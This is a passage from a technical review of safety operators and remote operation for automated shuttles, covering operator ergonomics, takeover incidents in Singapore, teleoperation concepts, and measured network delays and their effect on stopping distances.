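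Shuttle operators in the United States had complaints similar to those in Hamburg. For *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, a study funded by the US Department of Transportation, Fox and Martelaro (2025) observed and interviewed staff of a company that runs shuttles in several US cities. The operators' seats lacked lumbar support and cushioning, and the cabin layout forced them to keep turning to watch their surroundings. They had to raise their arms to use an awkwardly placed display, which made their inputs less accurate and tired them over time. At one site with complex traffic and frequent interventions, operators said the work was mentally and physically tiring. The onboard emergency call button connected to a support centre overseas instead of the company's own monitoring team.

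In Zhong and colleagues' pilot, the operators sat on a spare seat without a backrest, wearing a seat belt that did not suit the position. After many stops, they had to restart the shuttle with a software button that was awkward to reach. The service ran from 8:30 to 17:30 with a break of an hour and a half, which left enough time for about 15 rounds of the same half-hour route.

### Taking over without knowing why

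Poor transparency can lead an operator to intervene unnecessarily. On 17 January 2026, a ComfortDelGro vehicle on a road test in Punggol moved into the next lane for no reason the safety officer could see. The officer took over but could not complete the manoeuvre in time, and the vehicle hit a road divider.

Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) reviewed the accident with ComfortDelGro. According to LTA (2026), the vehicle had detected an object that was not on the road and correctly moved into the adjacent lane as a precaution. Based on a simulation without the manual intervention, the vehicle would probably have completed the manoeuvre safely and returned to its course.

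If the simulation is right, the officer's intervention turned a harmless lane change into a collision. But taking over was understandable, because the vehicle seemed to be changing lanes for no reason. A display that clearly marked the detected object might have shown the officer what the vehicle was reacting to. Schrank and colleagues recommend that the operator's display clearly show both the system's decisions and the reasons for them.

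LTA and ComfortDelGro also reviewed the procedures for switching between autonomous and manual driving and for deciding when to intervene. In the Ministry of Transport's *Managing Teething Issues of Autonomous Vehicle Shuttle Implementation in Punggol* (2026), the acting transport minister said that safety officers need time to get used to the vehicles' behaviour. Experience should help, but no rule can remove the dilemma, because an operator who waits to see whether a strange manoeuvre is justified will sometimes wait too long, as the safety driver did before the Gothenburg tram collision.

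In Gothenburg, the bus kept driving itself when the brake was pressed lightly, whereas in Punggol the officer's takeover switched the automation off, and the officer had to handle the whole manoeuvre when already short of time. Operators need to know in advance which inputs work alongside the automation and which replace it.

The takeover went better in a later incident in Punggol. On 5 November 2026, a vehicle run by the ride-hailing company Grab was turning left at a green light when a girl stepped onto the crossing, where the pedestrian light was also green. *AV on trial in Punggol nearly hits girl* (Chen, 2026) reports LTA's preliminary account. The vehicle had been tracking the girl and the woman with her, who had been standing still. When the girl began to cross, it braked and steered to the right. The safety operator then took over, kept braking and steered further away, continuing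 the software's manoeuvre without interrupting it. It is unknown whether the vehicle would have missed her without the operator's help. LTA told Grab to stop testing at such junctions until the investigation was over.

Singapore's overall record is free of injuries so far. Xinhua's *Singapore's autonomous vehicles travel 189,300 km in first 9 months of 2026* (2026) reports that passenger vehicles drove about 183,600 km of that total. LTA gave details of seven incidents between July and early December and found the automated vehicles not at fault in two of them. Because the vehicles had safety operators, this record can't show how the software would have done alone.

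### Staying attentive when little happens

A driver has to keep looking at the road to steer, but someone supervising a shuttle can look away for several seconds and usually nothing happens. Each uneventful minute makes the next check seem less necessary, and attention gradually drifts, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Trust in the automation can add to it, because people check a system less often when it is nearly always right.

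The operator then loses some situation awareness, which is the understanding of what is around the vehicle, what it means and what will happen next. Fox and Martelaro warn that long periods of inactivity can also erode driving skills and cause mode confusion, in which operators are unsure whether they or the software are driving. Because automation takes over the routine work, people are left mainly with rare, complex and dangerous situations, when these problems matter most.

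*Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* found that operators were generally alert enough and rarely reported stress, but often failed to look where they should have. When the situation called for a look, they failed to look left in 21% of cases, right in 38%, and to the rear in 58%. The missed rear checks are a particular concern because a shuttle may brake hard without warning, and the tram in Gothenburg hit the bus from behind.

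The study had only eight operators, and they differed considerably from one another. The percentages measure how often operators did not look, not whether they looked less as a shift went on, so they are not direct evidence of a vigilance decrement. Missed glances are also not always dangerous, because an operator who has seen from further back that a side street is empty may not need to look again at the junction.

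Operators in the Hamburg trials were busy. An operator who has to act every two minutes is more likely to suffer from strain than from boredom. One Bergedorf operator asked for more breaks because the constant possibility of having to intervene was stressful.

Better software would reduce that strain but make it harder to stay attentive. If HEAT's operators had needed to intervene a tenth as often, they would have waited an average of an hour and a half between interventions and still have had to react at once. They would also have had less practice at driving the shuttle by hand. A low intervention rate is therefore good evidence about the software, but it does not show that the operator is ready to take over.

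## Remote control: from advising the shuttle to driving it

When the operator moves from the shuttle to a desk, the shuttle still waits behind parked vans and at junctions it cannot judge, and the operator has to get it going again using cameras and a mobile network. Zhong and colleagues concluded from their pilot that shuttles need teleoperation. They thought it feasible because automated vehicles already have good sensors and powerful computers, and because mobile networks have improved. But they warned that road situations are often too complex for an easy decision, that a delay of half a second can cause an accident, and that a system has to work over a large enough area to be useful.

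How much these difficulties matter depends on what the operator sends. A remote driver sends a continuous stream of steering and speed commands, while a remote assistant may send a single "yes". A shuttle stopped behind a delivery van on a two-way street can illustrate the whole range. The van fills most of the lane, the centre line is solid, and the shuttle needs about 15 metres of the oncoming lane to get past.

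### From the camera to the wheels

*A Vehicle System for Navigating Among Vulnerable Road Users Including Remote Operation* (De Groot, Bertipaglia and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete remote-driving system at Delft University of Technology. The vehicle was a Toyota Prius on a closed track, but a shuttle would need the same chain of equipment.

Cameras on the car film the surroundings, and a microphone beside the driver's seat picks up sound. A computer compresses the video, because a single high-definition camera would otherwise produce about 1.5 gigabits per second. The car sends video, sound and vibration data over a 5G network to the operator's station, which has three curved 32-inch monitors, noise-cancelling headphones and a racing seat on a moving platform. The operator drives with a steering wheel and pedals made for computer games. The station sends these inputs back over the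 network, and an electronic interface in the car passes them to the steering and the drive.

A driverless vehicle also has to check what the remote operator sends before acting on it. In the German research project UNICARagil, the vehicle verified that the data had arrived intact and that it could safely carry out the operator's plan. It also monitored the connection and began an automatic stop when it detected a loss, with a threshold of 80 milliseconds.

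In remote driving, both the operator's view of the road and their steering commands travel over the network. In remote assistance, the operator sends advice over the network while the shuttle's own sensors and software keep detecting obstacles and braking for them, which is faster and doesn't depend on that advice.

### What the operator cannot see or feel

An operator in the cabin feels the shuttle brake, judges distances with two eyes and can turn round to look behind. A flat screen gives no stereoscopic depth, so a remote operator has to estimate from size and perspective whether an approaching car is 40 or 60 metres away. The cameras may leave blind spots, and many remote-control stations have no sound, so the operator would miss a siren or a cyclist's shout. *Introducing ROADS* (Colley, Westhauser and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier project in which 15 people supervised ten automated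 trucks and had to help in five situations. The participants asked for an all-round view and were unsure when the truck could take over again.

The Delft station reproduced the car's vibrations to restore some of the missing sensations. Participants drove five laps from the driver's seat, five from the station with motion feedback and five from the station without it. In both remote conditions they drove faster, turned the wheel further and produced stronger forward and sideways accelerations than in the car. They also rated the experience lower and completed the set tasks less successfully. The motion feedback made no significant difference to any of the driving measures.

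De Groot and colleagues suggest that a simpler station without motion could be enough for safe driving at low speed, but their results only partly support this. The motion platform had no measurable benefit, though the paper does not give the number of participants, so a small benefit may have gone unnoticed. Remote driving was much worse than ordinary driving with or without the platform. The stronger accelerations would also matter more in a shuttle, where passengers may be standing, than in a Prius.

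### Steering wheel and pedals

*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) divides teleoperation into six concepts, three for remote driving and three for remote assistance. In direct control, the most direct of the six, the operator continuously sends the desired steering angle and speed.

To pass the van, the operator looks down the street through the cameras, waits for a gap, steers out and steers back. Nothing on board corrects a mistake, so avoiding a collision is up to the operator. If a command arrives late, the shuttle continues with the previous one. At 10 km/h it travels 1.4 metres in half a second, which could easily be more than the space between it and the van. If the connection fails halfway past the van, the automatic stop leaves the shuttle in the oncoming lane.

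The method is flexible. If the van driver opens a door or a cyclist appears, the operator can change course at once, without having to describe the new situation to the software.

### A computer that can overrule the driver

In shared control, the operator still uses a steering wheel and pedals, but a computer in the vehicle checks each input for danger. *Uncoupled Shared Control Designs for Teleoperation of Highly-Automated Vehicles* (Schimpe, 2023) develops two versions, one in which the computer can change only the speed and one in which it can also change the steering. In the second, the computer plans a short distance ahead and looks for the steering and speed closest to what the operator wants that keep the vehicle clear of detected obstacles.

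If the operator steers back into the lane before the rear of the shuttle has passed the van, the speed-only version would brake, and the other could also delay the steering until there was room. A late or wrong command is therefore less dangerous than under direct control, but the operator still depends on a continuous connection. The corrections can also be confusing because the vehicle does not do what the operator commanded, which adds mental work unless the display shows what is happening.

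The computer can protect the shuttle only from what its sensors detect. The Arma's lidar has a range of 40 metres, so the computer would not detect a car approaching from 60 metres away, and the remote operator would have to notice it on the video. Brecht and colleagues point out that shared control may also work badly when the software detects objects that do not exist. A shuttle that had stopped for steam from a manhole would brake again when the remote operator tried to drive it through, unless the operator could override the detection.

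### Drawing a path

In trajectory guidance, the operator plans the route past the obstacle and the vehicle steers along it. Majstorovic, Hoffmann and Diermeyer built such a system for UNICARagil and describe it in *Trajectory Guidance* (2024). The operator clicks points on a picture of the road. Software joins them with a smooth curve and sets a speed for each part of it, based on the bends and limits on acceleration. The vehicle checks the plan and reports whether it passes. The operator then looks at the street again, because the traffic may have changed, and approves or rejects the plan. While the vehicle follows the path, the operator has to keep watching and can press an emergency stop.

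To get the shuttle past the van, the operator would place a few points around it and wait for a gap before approving the path. The shuttle then has the complete path on board, so a short network delay no longer makes it swerve. But a path can become wrong after approval, for instance if the van pulls away, and then the stop command has to arrive in time. In development tests, the vehicle began its safe stop about 70 milliseconds after the operator pressed the button. At 5 km/h, it would have moved about 10 centimetres by then.

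The UNICARagil team compared this method with direct control at a public demonstration on a test track in Aldenhoven, Germany. The test used the taxi, one of the project's four prototypes, rather than the shuttle. The taxi drove itself round a 1.1-kilometre circuit with passengers and a safety driver on board, and stopped at an improvised construction site. One experienced operator then guided it past the site, a straight-line distance of roughly 60 metres, seven times with a wheel and pedals and seven times with a mouse and keyboard.

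| Average per run | Direct control | Trajectory guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Planning the path | – | 21.4 s |
| Driving | 56.7 s | 51.2 s |
| Total | 56.7 s | 72.6 s |
| Average speed | 4.1 km/h | 4.3 km/h |

Trajectory guidance with a mouse took 28% longer overall than steering with a wheel, although the driving itself was about 10% quicker and the paths kept further from the obstacles. These times exclude the average of 35.7 seconds that the vehicle needed to switch from automated driving to remote control. Including the switch, passengers waited or moved slowly for about 92 seconds with the wheel and 108 with the mouse, a difference of about 17%.

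The comparison provides little evidence about safety because the obstacles did not move and the vehicle used a private mobile network. The operator also did all seven wheel runs first, so practice on the same construction site may have helped in the mouse runs. Majstorovic and colleagues call the test a proof of concept and name a collision-avoidance module as a logical next step.

Waypoint guidance looks almost the same as trajectory guidance on the operator's screen, but it divides responsibility differently. The operator again marks points along a route, but the vehicle treats them as suggestions, checks them and works out its own trajectory. Because the vehicle remains responsible for avoiding collisions, Brecht and colleagues count waypoint guidance as remote assistance and trajectory guidance as remote driving. The drawback is a jerky ride for passengers, since the vehicle may finish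 one set of points and stop before the next arrives.

### Choosing a manoeuvre

The operator has less to do if the vehicle can find its own way past an obstacle. In collaborative planning, the software proposes one or more paths and the operator picks one. When the shuttle is behind the van, the operator might choose between passing on the left and continuing to wait. The Stavanger bus works similarly when it sends its control centre a request for permission to overtake.

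If the operator's answer comes late, the shuttle waits longer. A correct answer can also become unsafe before it arrives if a car comes round the corner, so the software has to check the oncoming lane again just before the shuttle pulls out. That check reaches no further than the shuttle's sensors, so even an operator who only chooses between two buttons needs a camera view far down the street.

*Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads* (Wolf, Krauss and colleagues, 2025) treats crossing a solid centre line as a temporary extension of the operational design domain, so the operator has to keep watching until the shuttle is back within its normal limits. Clicking on a path takes a second, but in this case the operator cannot turn to another shuttle straight afterwards.

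Collaborative planning also requires the most from the vehicle, and would be useless for a shuttle like the Arma, which cannot leave its stored path.

### Confirming an object or giving permission

Sometimes the vehicle could plan a path but misidentifies what is in front of it. In perception modification, the operator corrects the software's model of the surroundings, most simply by removing an object that is not there. This would be an efficient way to handle the steam from manholes.

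A shuttle may wait behind a parked van because its software has mistaken the van for the end of a traffic queue. Removing the van from the software's model of the road would be dangerous because the van is really there, but an operator can relabel it as parked so that the planner can route the shuttle around it. More elaborate systems could also let the operator mark part of the oncoming lane as drivable.

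A late correction usually only causes a delay, unless the van has started to move in the meantime. A false correction can make the software ignore a real obstacle, such as a pedestrian who appears on camera only as a blurred shape. The system therefore needs a separate emergency brake that works directly from the sensors, unless the operator keeps watching.

The smallest message a remote operator can send is permission to continue. The shuttle waits at a junction until the operator lets it proceed, much as the on-board operators in Hamburg did with a button. The shuttle still steers and brakes for objects in its path. But if it needs permission because its software cannot predict what vehicles from the side will do, the operator's judgement of the cross traffic is the main protection against a collision. Permission that arrives two seconds late may send the shuttle into a gap that has closed.

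An Arma would not get past the van with permission alone either. The remote operator could at least sound the horn, which Wolf and colleagues list as a remote function along with the lights and a stop command.

### Which method works best

To find out why automated vehicles need help, Brecht and colleagues analysed 2,629 disengagements of test vehicles in California, reported between December 2020 and November 2021. They judged that a remote operator could have resolved the causes of about 79%. A quarter involved path planning, which in their scheme includes double-parked vehicles. Most of the causes they ruled out were technical, such as actuator failures. Nobody tried to solve these cases remotely, so the 79% is an estimate of what is possible in principle. Shuttles on a fixed path probably have a different mix of problems.

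Previous experiments had each compared direct control with one other concept, and together they covered only a few of the six. Studies had found fewer collisions with shared control, and one had found less mental load with perception modification. To compare all six, the researchers invited eight specialists from universities and teleoperation companies to a workshop. They watched simulated scenes in which a vehicle got stuck. For each scene, they rated every concept from 1 to 5 on several criteria and then ranked the concepts. The table shows the ranks for three of the five scenes and two of the criteria, with 1 as the best.

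| | Double-parked vehicle | Left turn through traffic | Unmapped roadworks | Low risk from operator error | Coping with a poor network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Shared control | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Trajectory guidance | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Waypoint guidance | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Collaborative planning | 1 (tied) | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Perception modification | 1 (tied) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

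The double-parked vehicle was in almost exactly the same situation as the delivery van, on a street with a solid centre line. The specialists preferred the two least direct methods there, but ranked them near the bottom for a left turn through oncoming traffic. Half of them thought perception modification could not solve the turn, since the software had not misperceived anything. The specialists favoured remote driving when a situation changes during the manoeuvre or the vehicle has to negotiate with other road users. An assistant could therefore send the shuttle past the van with one click on a quiet street, but a remote driver might do better on a busy one, where oncoming drivers have to slow down or wave the shuttle through.

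Shared control came first in the final overall ranking because it suited the widest range of problems, and collaborative planning and perception modification tied for second. Brecht and colleagues recommend building those three. But the specialists judged the methods from descriptions and videos, without operating any of them. They also assumed that direct control and trajectory guidance had no collision avoidance, so both methods ranked low partly because they lacked a safeguard that engineers could add.

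Colley and colleagues followed in 2025 with an experiment in which 23 people used three of the methods. The participants had an average age of 24 and no experience of remote operation. On a single monitor, they watched from above as simulated cars approached motorway roadworks at about 120 km/h. They had two minutes to guide between one and four cars through by choosing a path the software offered, clicking waypoints or drawing a line with the mouse. The cars avoided collisions themselves.

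| | Choosing an offered path | Clicking waypoints | Drawing with the mouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum inputs per car, without zooming | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Workload (20-point scale; lower is better) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| Usability (0 to 100) | 82.5 | 65.2 | 58.5 |

Choosing a path also kept the cars closest to the middle of the lane and left them waiting the least. With four cars at once, participants who drew paths left far more requests unhandled than those who used the other methods. The paper's summary says that choosing a path satisfied participants less, but its detailed results show the opposite.

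The participants ranked the methods in the same order as the specialists had a year earlier, which makes the ranking more credible. The experiment favored the winning method, though, because the software could always offer a suitable path. Colley and colleagues recommend keeping waypoints as a backup for when it cannot. They also left out network delay, and a shuttle behind a van moves at a tenth of the speed.

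Both papers use the term "trajectory guidance", but the UNICARagil operator clicked six or seven points, which is closer to what Colley and colleagues call waypoint guidance. The poor result for drawing therefore should not be used to judge the UNICARagil system.

Other work since 2024 has tried to combine the methods. Wolf and colleagues, who include an engineer from the shuttle manufacturer EasyMile, studied what safety drivers do at two sites. With other specialists, they then drew up a single process in which a remote operator can monitor a vehicle, stop it, restart its automation, assist it or drive it. Their version for Germany left out remote driving, which German law did not yet allow.

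### Workstations for public transport

A public transport control centre has to deal with timetables and passengers as well as blocked lanes. *Teleoperation of Highly Automated Vehicles in Public Transport* (Kettwich, Schrank and Oehl, 2021) describes a workstation designed for this at the German Aerospace Center. Video screens showed the view from the shuttle, and another screen showed its technical state, position and next stops. A central screen listed incoming problems, led the operator through the steps for solving them and linked to other people who might have to help. The operator also had a map of the shuttles and, instead of a steering wheel, a touchscreen for setting waypoints, for instance to move a stranded shuttle out of the way.

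Experts, apparently twelve judging from the statistics, tried the prototype in three scenarios. They rated its functions 4.6 out of 5 for usefulness, with the video images among the highest. Their workload scores were between 3.5 and 6.0, far below the midpoint of 11. But situation awareness, which remote operators lack most, scored between 3.0 and 3.2, not significantly above the midpoint of 3, so the experts did not feel especially well informed about what was happening around the shuttle.

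Their suggestions point to some of the reasons. Several wanted cameras they could turn or zoom, a view of the shuttle from outside, and the number of passengers on board. They asked for a sound when a new problem came in and colours to show which problem was most urgent, with passengers' emergency calls at the top. Four praised the way the information was spread across the screens, while others wanted fewer monitors, and one thought a single monitor would do. Some also wanted quicker safety checks before a clearance. That would save time at every stop, but the checks are meant to make the operator look before releasing the shuttle.

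The Delft station, with its wheel and three large screens, suits a person who drives one vehicle, while the German Aerospace Center's desk suits someone who looks after several and occasionally redirects one. Wolf and colleagues split these jobs between a fleet manager, who keeps an overview and handles most communication, and a remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time. They cite researchers who argue that nobody can do both jobs at once, because understanding a traffic situation takes too much attention.

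### The shuttles in Bryan, Texas

One of the first attempts to use remote assistance on public streets was in Bryan, Texas. Texas A&M University's *Texas A&M launches autonomous shuttle project in downtown Bryan* (2018) describes two electric trolleys, each with four passenger seats, that were to drive at no more than 7 to 10 mph (11 to 16 km/h) on a two-block route that took about five minutes. Each carried two student workers, a safety driver and a navigator. Service began in October 2018 and paused over the December holidays, according to the City of Bryan's *Downtown Bryan Self-Driving Trolley*.

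In August 2019, Designated Driver, a teleoperation company from Portland, Oregon, announced its first commercial deployment on public roads with these shuttles. METRO Magazine's *Texas A&M adding tech to remotely control autonomous shuttle* (2019) quotes the project's leader, Srikanth Saripalli, as saying that safety drivers most often had to intervene at four-way intersections and stops. A remote assistant would therefore begin by authorising the shuttle to proceed there. Later, the company would add the ability to send alternative routes round obstacles such as delivery vans. The remote system would eventually replace the safety driver, but the navigator would stay on board to help passengers.

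A street test had begun by November 2019, when Mobility Engineering's article *Far and Away* reported that remote staff monitored the shuttles and authorised restarts after stops for signals or pedestrians. The route had just doubled in length. The article's opening describes the shuttle as among the first on public streets to replace the safety driver with a remote operator. But it also quotes Saripalli calling the removal of the safety driver a "goal", with remote supervision as a necessary step towards it, so the safety driver was probably still on board.

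The university's researchers also worked on remote driving. Unmanned Lab's undated project page, *Teleoperation for Autonomous Shuttles*, describes manual control of the shuttles over four separate 4G connections and lists reducing the operator's stress as a research goal. It does not mention whether anyone drove a shuttle this way with passengers on board or in traffic. None of these accounts confirms that the alternative routes came into use, or reports how often remote staff stepped in, how long the shuttles waited for an answer, or how often the person on board still had to act.

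## The network link: delay, picture quality and lost connections

Network delay ruled out driving the Las Vegas shuttle from Lyon, although the NTSB does not say how long the delay was. Part of the delay comes from distance. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a picture takes at least 45 milliseconds (ms) to cover the 9,000 kilometres to Lyon, and a command takes at least another 45 ms to get back.

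An operator in the same city would avoid nearly all of that delay but would still see the street late, because cameras, computers and steering motors add more at both ends of the link.

### Where the delay comes from

End-to-end latency is the time from an event in front of the camera to the vehicle's response, excluding the operator's reaction time. Six stages add to it: the camera, video encoding, the uplink (the network connection from the vehicle to the control centre), the operator's display, the transmission of the command back to the vehicle, and the actuators that steer and brake. The camera alone can add up to 33 ms, because at 30 frames per second it captures a picture only once every 33 ms.

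Engineers call the first four steps together glass-to-glass latency, from the glass of the lens to the glass of the screen.

Most researchers measure only this first part. Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, measured the whole loop at the University of Luxembourg. They attached motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and a research car's steering wheel. When the car's wheel began to turn, a lamp lit up in front of the car's camera, and a light sensor on the operator's screen detected when the lamp appeared there. Over commercial 4G and 5G networks, the loop took about 500 ms on average, and commands and steering accounted for up to 60% of that. The car stood still in a car park because the cables made driving difficult, so the figure leaves out the variation that a moving vehicle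 experiences.

A faster network would not necessarily help much. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier test at the same university, using a Kia Soul on a commercial 5G network. A test message took 28 ms to cross the network and return, but the picture took 202 ms on average to get from the camera to the screen, and sometimes more than 300 ms. A command and the car's reply took 47 ms, but the steering could lag up to 750 ms behind the command. The researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h, based on the delays and not on a test of how well people drove.

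Few tests have used an actual shuttle. In one, described in TelecomDrive's *TalTech, Pylot and Telia Test Self-Driving Shuttle*, an operator in Munich could take over the Estonian iseAuto shuttle. The article quotes TalTech's Raivo Sell as saying that 5G allows remote control "without a delay", but it includes no measurements, and the claim is hard to take literally given the Luxembourg results.

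### How far the shuttle travels in the meantime

The distance a vehicle covers during the delay is its speed multiplied by the length of the delay:

d = v × t

| Speed | 120 ms | 300 ms | 500 ms | 850 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 km/h | 0.2 m | 0.5 m | 0.8 m | 1.4 m |
| 10 km/h | 0.3 m | 0.8 m | 1.4 m | 2.4 m |
| 25 km/h | 0.8 m | 2.1 m | 3.5 m | 5.9 m |

The operator's reaction time and the braking distance come on top of this. If the operator reacts after a time r and the vehicle brakes with a steady deceleration a, the total stopping distance is

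D = v × (t + r) + v² / (2a)

A remotely controlled shuttle travelling at 25 km/h would need about 20 metres to stop if the delay were 500 ms, the operator reacted in one second and the shuttle braked at 2.5 m/s², about as hard as the Gothenburg bus did. It would travel 3.5 metres during the delay, 6.9 metres while the operator reacted and 9.6 metres while braking. An equally quick operator on board would stop it in 16.6 metres, if the on-board controls acted instantly.

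The extra 3.5 metres matter because a braking vehicle loses most of its speed in the last few metres. If a pedestrian were standing 16.6 metres ahead, the shuttle with an on-board operator would stop just in time, but the remotely driven shuttle would hit the pedestrian at 15 km/h.

Delay also makes steering harder. An operator who turns the wheel to pass a parked van sees no effect for half a second and may turn it further. The shuttle then swings out more than intended, and the operator has to steer back, again seeing the result late.

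### Measurements on real networks

The lowest published total delay comes from Hungary. In a test described by Krecht, Budai and colleagues (2023) in *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles*, a remote driver controlled a passenger car from about 150 kilometres away, between Zalaegerszeg and Győr. The network round trip averaged about 30 ms, and the total was about 120 ms with software and actuators included. They considered this good enough for normal urban speeds. But they used a private 5G network, which doesn't share its capacity with the public's phones, and they report only averages. They also don't say whether the 120 ms includes the camera and screen, which alone took longer than that in Luxembourg.

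*Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (Cauchi, Solida and colleagues, 2026) compared roadside radio with 5G in a test area in Modena, northern Italy. A vehicle sent the same video over both while driving at an average of 30 km/h. The roadside radio was faster for about 97% of packets, typically taking 2 to 3 ms compared with 18 to 20 ms for 5G. But its coverage ended abruptly at some junctions and wherever buildings blocked the signal. The 5G network covered the whole route but sometimes lost about one packet in ten in dense streets.

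Cauchi and colleagues measured the glass-to-glass latency separately in a laboratory, at 150 to 160 ms. They added the network delay, for a total of 162 to 178 ms, and concluded that remote driving was feasible. This total exceeds the 100 to 150 ms that they name as the usual target for the whole loop, even without the delay from the steering and brakes. The laboratory test also used a different video format from the road test.

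The most detailed measurements come from *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks* (Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), which tested the networks that the public uses in Minneapolis for about six months. A research car drove some 70 loops through the city centre, sending camera and lidar data to a nearby server through ordinary smartphones. The study compared the delays with industry targets of 100 ms for getting a picture to the operator and 20 ms for getting a command to the vehicle. Commands took a median of 17 ms, but more than a third missed the target. When the car sent the original feed from its front camera, 29% of the pictures took longer than 100 ms.

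### Why the worst moments matter more than the average

A moving vehicle regularly has to switch from one base station to the next. In Minneapolis, the network delay for a picture nearly doubled during a typical switch, from 48 to 89 ms. When the car turned a corner, its connection sometimes jumped to another base station and back within 15 seconds. Several switches close together could hold up the video for seconds.

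The worst periods of delay could last more than half a minute. On one drive with three cameras, the network's capacity collapsed and the delay rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds. At 25 km/h, a shuttle travels 28 metres in 4 seconds, so its operator might see an empty crossing that the shuttle has already passed.

An average can hide occasional long delays. If pictures arrive after 100 ms for 99% of the time and after 4 seconds for the remaining 1%, the average is 139 ms, which is lower than the laboratory figure from Modena. Remote drivers can learn to allow for a constant delay by steering a little earlier, but not for one that keeps changing.

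University of Minnesota CTS's *Remote driving of autonomous vehicles* describes one possible remedy for delay, a "predictive display". It uses generative AI to estimate the vehicle's current surroundings from data about half a second old. Early tests suggest it helps remote drivers. But it can only extrapolate from what the cameras recorded, so it could not show a child who ran out from behind a van during that half-second.

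### Why the uplink limits the picture

Phone companies design their networks mainly for downloads. In Minneapolis, T-Mobile's network could send an average of 527 megabits per second to the car but receive only 78 from it. A single camera needs about 8 megabits per second. Four cameras and one detailed lidar need 309, almost all of it for the lidar. The lidar would help the operator judge distances.

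When a vehicle sends more data than the uplink can carry, the data waits in a queue and the video falls further and further behind. Fezeu and colleagues found that a single lidar scan took about 6 seconds to arrive, and still took 2 seconds after they had thinned out the data. When two vehicles sent lidar data at the same time, the median delay more than doubled. This could be a problem for any service that might need to drive several shuttles remotely in the same street.

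Compressing the video with a modern format reduced the share of late front-camera pictures from 29% to 0.5%. That is still about nine late pictures a minute, and they tend to occur in clusters when the connection is poor. With three cameras, which an operator needs for turning or changing lanes, between 4% and 13% of pictures were late, depending on the streaming software.

Some software reduces the picture quality automatically when the network slows down. In one Minneapolis test, this software took about ten seconds to react to a sudden drop in capacity, by which time a queue of data had formed. Fezeu and colleagues argue that the software should use information from the radio equipment, which detects the problem much sooner.

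Compressing the video saves time on the network, but heavy compression blurs the picture, so the operator needs longer to recognise what is in it. In a 2022 experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, reaction times were significantly longer at the two lowest quality levels tested.

### An experiment with delay and picture quality

Poor connections often cause delay and a bad picture at the same time, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) varied the two separately in a driving simulator at the Technical University of Munich. The 25 participants, mostly young people from the university, drove a simulated car through situations in which automated vehicles tend to get stuck or fail, such as roadworks, passengers getting off a bus and a faulty level crossing.

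Each participant completed five drives. On four of them, the researchers added either 100 or 300 ms of delay and sent the video at either 500 or 2,000 kilobits per second. The fifth had no added delay and a much better picture, at 9,000 kilobits per second. The simulator already had a delay of about 413 ms, so the total delay on the four drives with added delay was roughly 500 to 700 ms. The paper calls the 413 ms glass-to-glass latency, but the researchers measured the whole loop, from a steering input to its visible effect on the screen.

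They then compared average speeds with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data can rule out a difference larger than a chosen margin, in this case 2 km/h. An ordinary test may show no difference simply because there are too few participants. With 300 ms of added delay and the better of the two compressed pictures, participants' average speed was equivalent to that on the best drive, within the 2 km/h margin. With the same delay and the worse picture, the test could not establish equivalence, and participants were significantly slower in a direct comparison.

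The experiment compared a total delay of about 700 ms with one of 413 ms, so this result doesn't show that a delay of 300 ms is harmless. Keeping the same speed may also be unsafe. At 23 km/h, roughly the average in the experiment, a car travels almost two metres further in an extra 300 ms, so a cautious driver would have slowed down.

Other results suggest that the longer delay did make driving harder. Participants changed steering direction more often with 300 ms of added delay than with 100 ms. They also crashed about 2.3 times as often, but crashes were rare, and the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 7.6. The clearest effects were in heart measurements, but these are hard to interpret because the results table shows increases in both heart rate and the time between heartbeats, when one should fall as the other rises.

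### The Swiss tests at walking pace

*Sicherer Betrieb fahrerloser automatisierter Fahrzeuge* (Zumkehr, Scherwey and Hanachi, 2026), a study for the Swiss roads office, found that remote drivers could manage even longer delays if the vehicle moved slowly enough. Operators drove the Loxo Alpha, a delivery vehicle, and the Smartshuttle of the Bern University of Applied Sciences through a slalom course with constant delays of 110 to 850 ms. At up to 6 km/h, the vehicles remained stable and precise throughout that range.

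Two of the project's leaders, interviewed in Sauvain's *When no one is behind the wheel*, said that operators could still manoeuvre with delays of 1,000 to 1,250 ms but had to concentrate harder. The leaders also said that there was no tested concept for remote driving at higher speeds.

The team also tested a common situation in which a vehicle needs a remote driver. They put harmless objects such as branches and plastic bags in front of the vehicles, which stopped as designed. The operator then either steered around the object or drove over it at less than 1 km/h.

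These results are more relevant to shuttles than most, because one of the vehicles was a shuttle. But the two operators whom Sauvain names were experienced and led parts of the project. The delays were constant, unlike those in Minneapolis, and the slalom course had no pedestrians or oncoming cars. The study therefore supports having a trained operator with a steady connection move a stuck shuttle a short distance at walking pace, but not drive one along its route.

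### Why the limits differ so much

Researchers have proposed very different limits on delay. Provost and colleagues cite one study in which driving got worse above 100 ms and became unacceptable above 500 ms, and another that recommended a maximum of 170 ms. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Neumeier and colleagues in which a delay of 150 ms made no significant difference. In that experiment, 300 ms clearly impaired driving between traffic cones but was often tolerable in simple or slow manoeuvres.

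Speed explains much of the variation in delay limits. A vehicle travels 1.4 metres in 850 ms at 6 km/h and in 170 ms at 30 km/h, so limits of 850 ms and 170 ms can be compatible. The task also matters, since a narrow gap leaves less room for a late correction than an empty road does.

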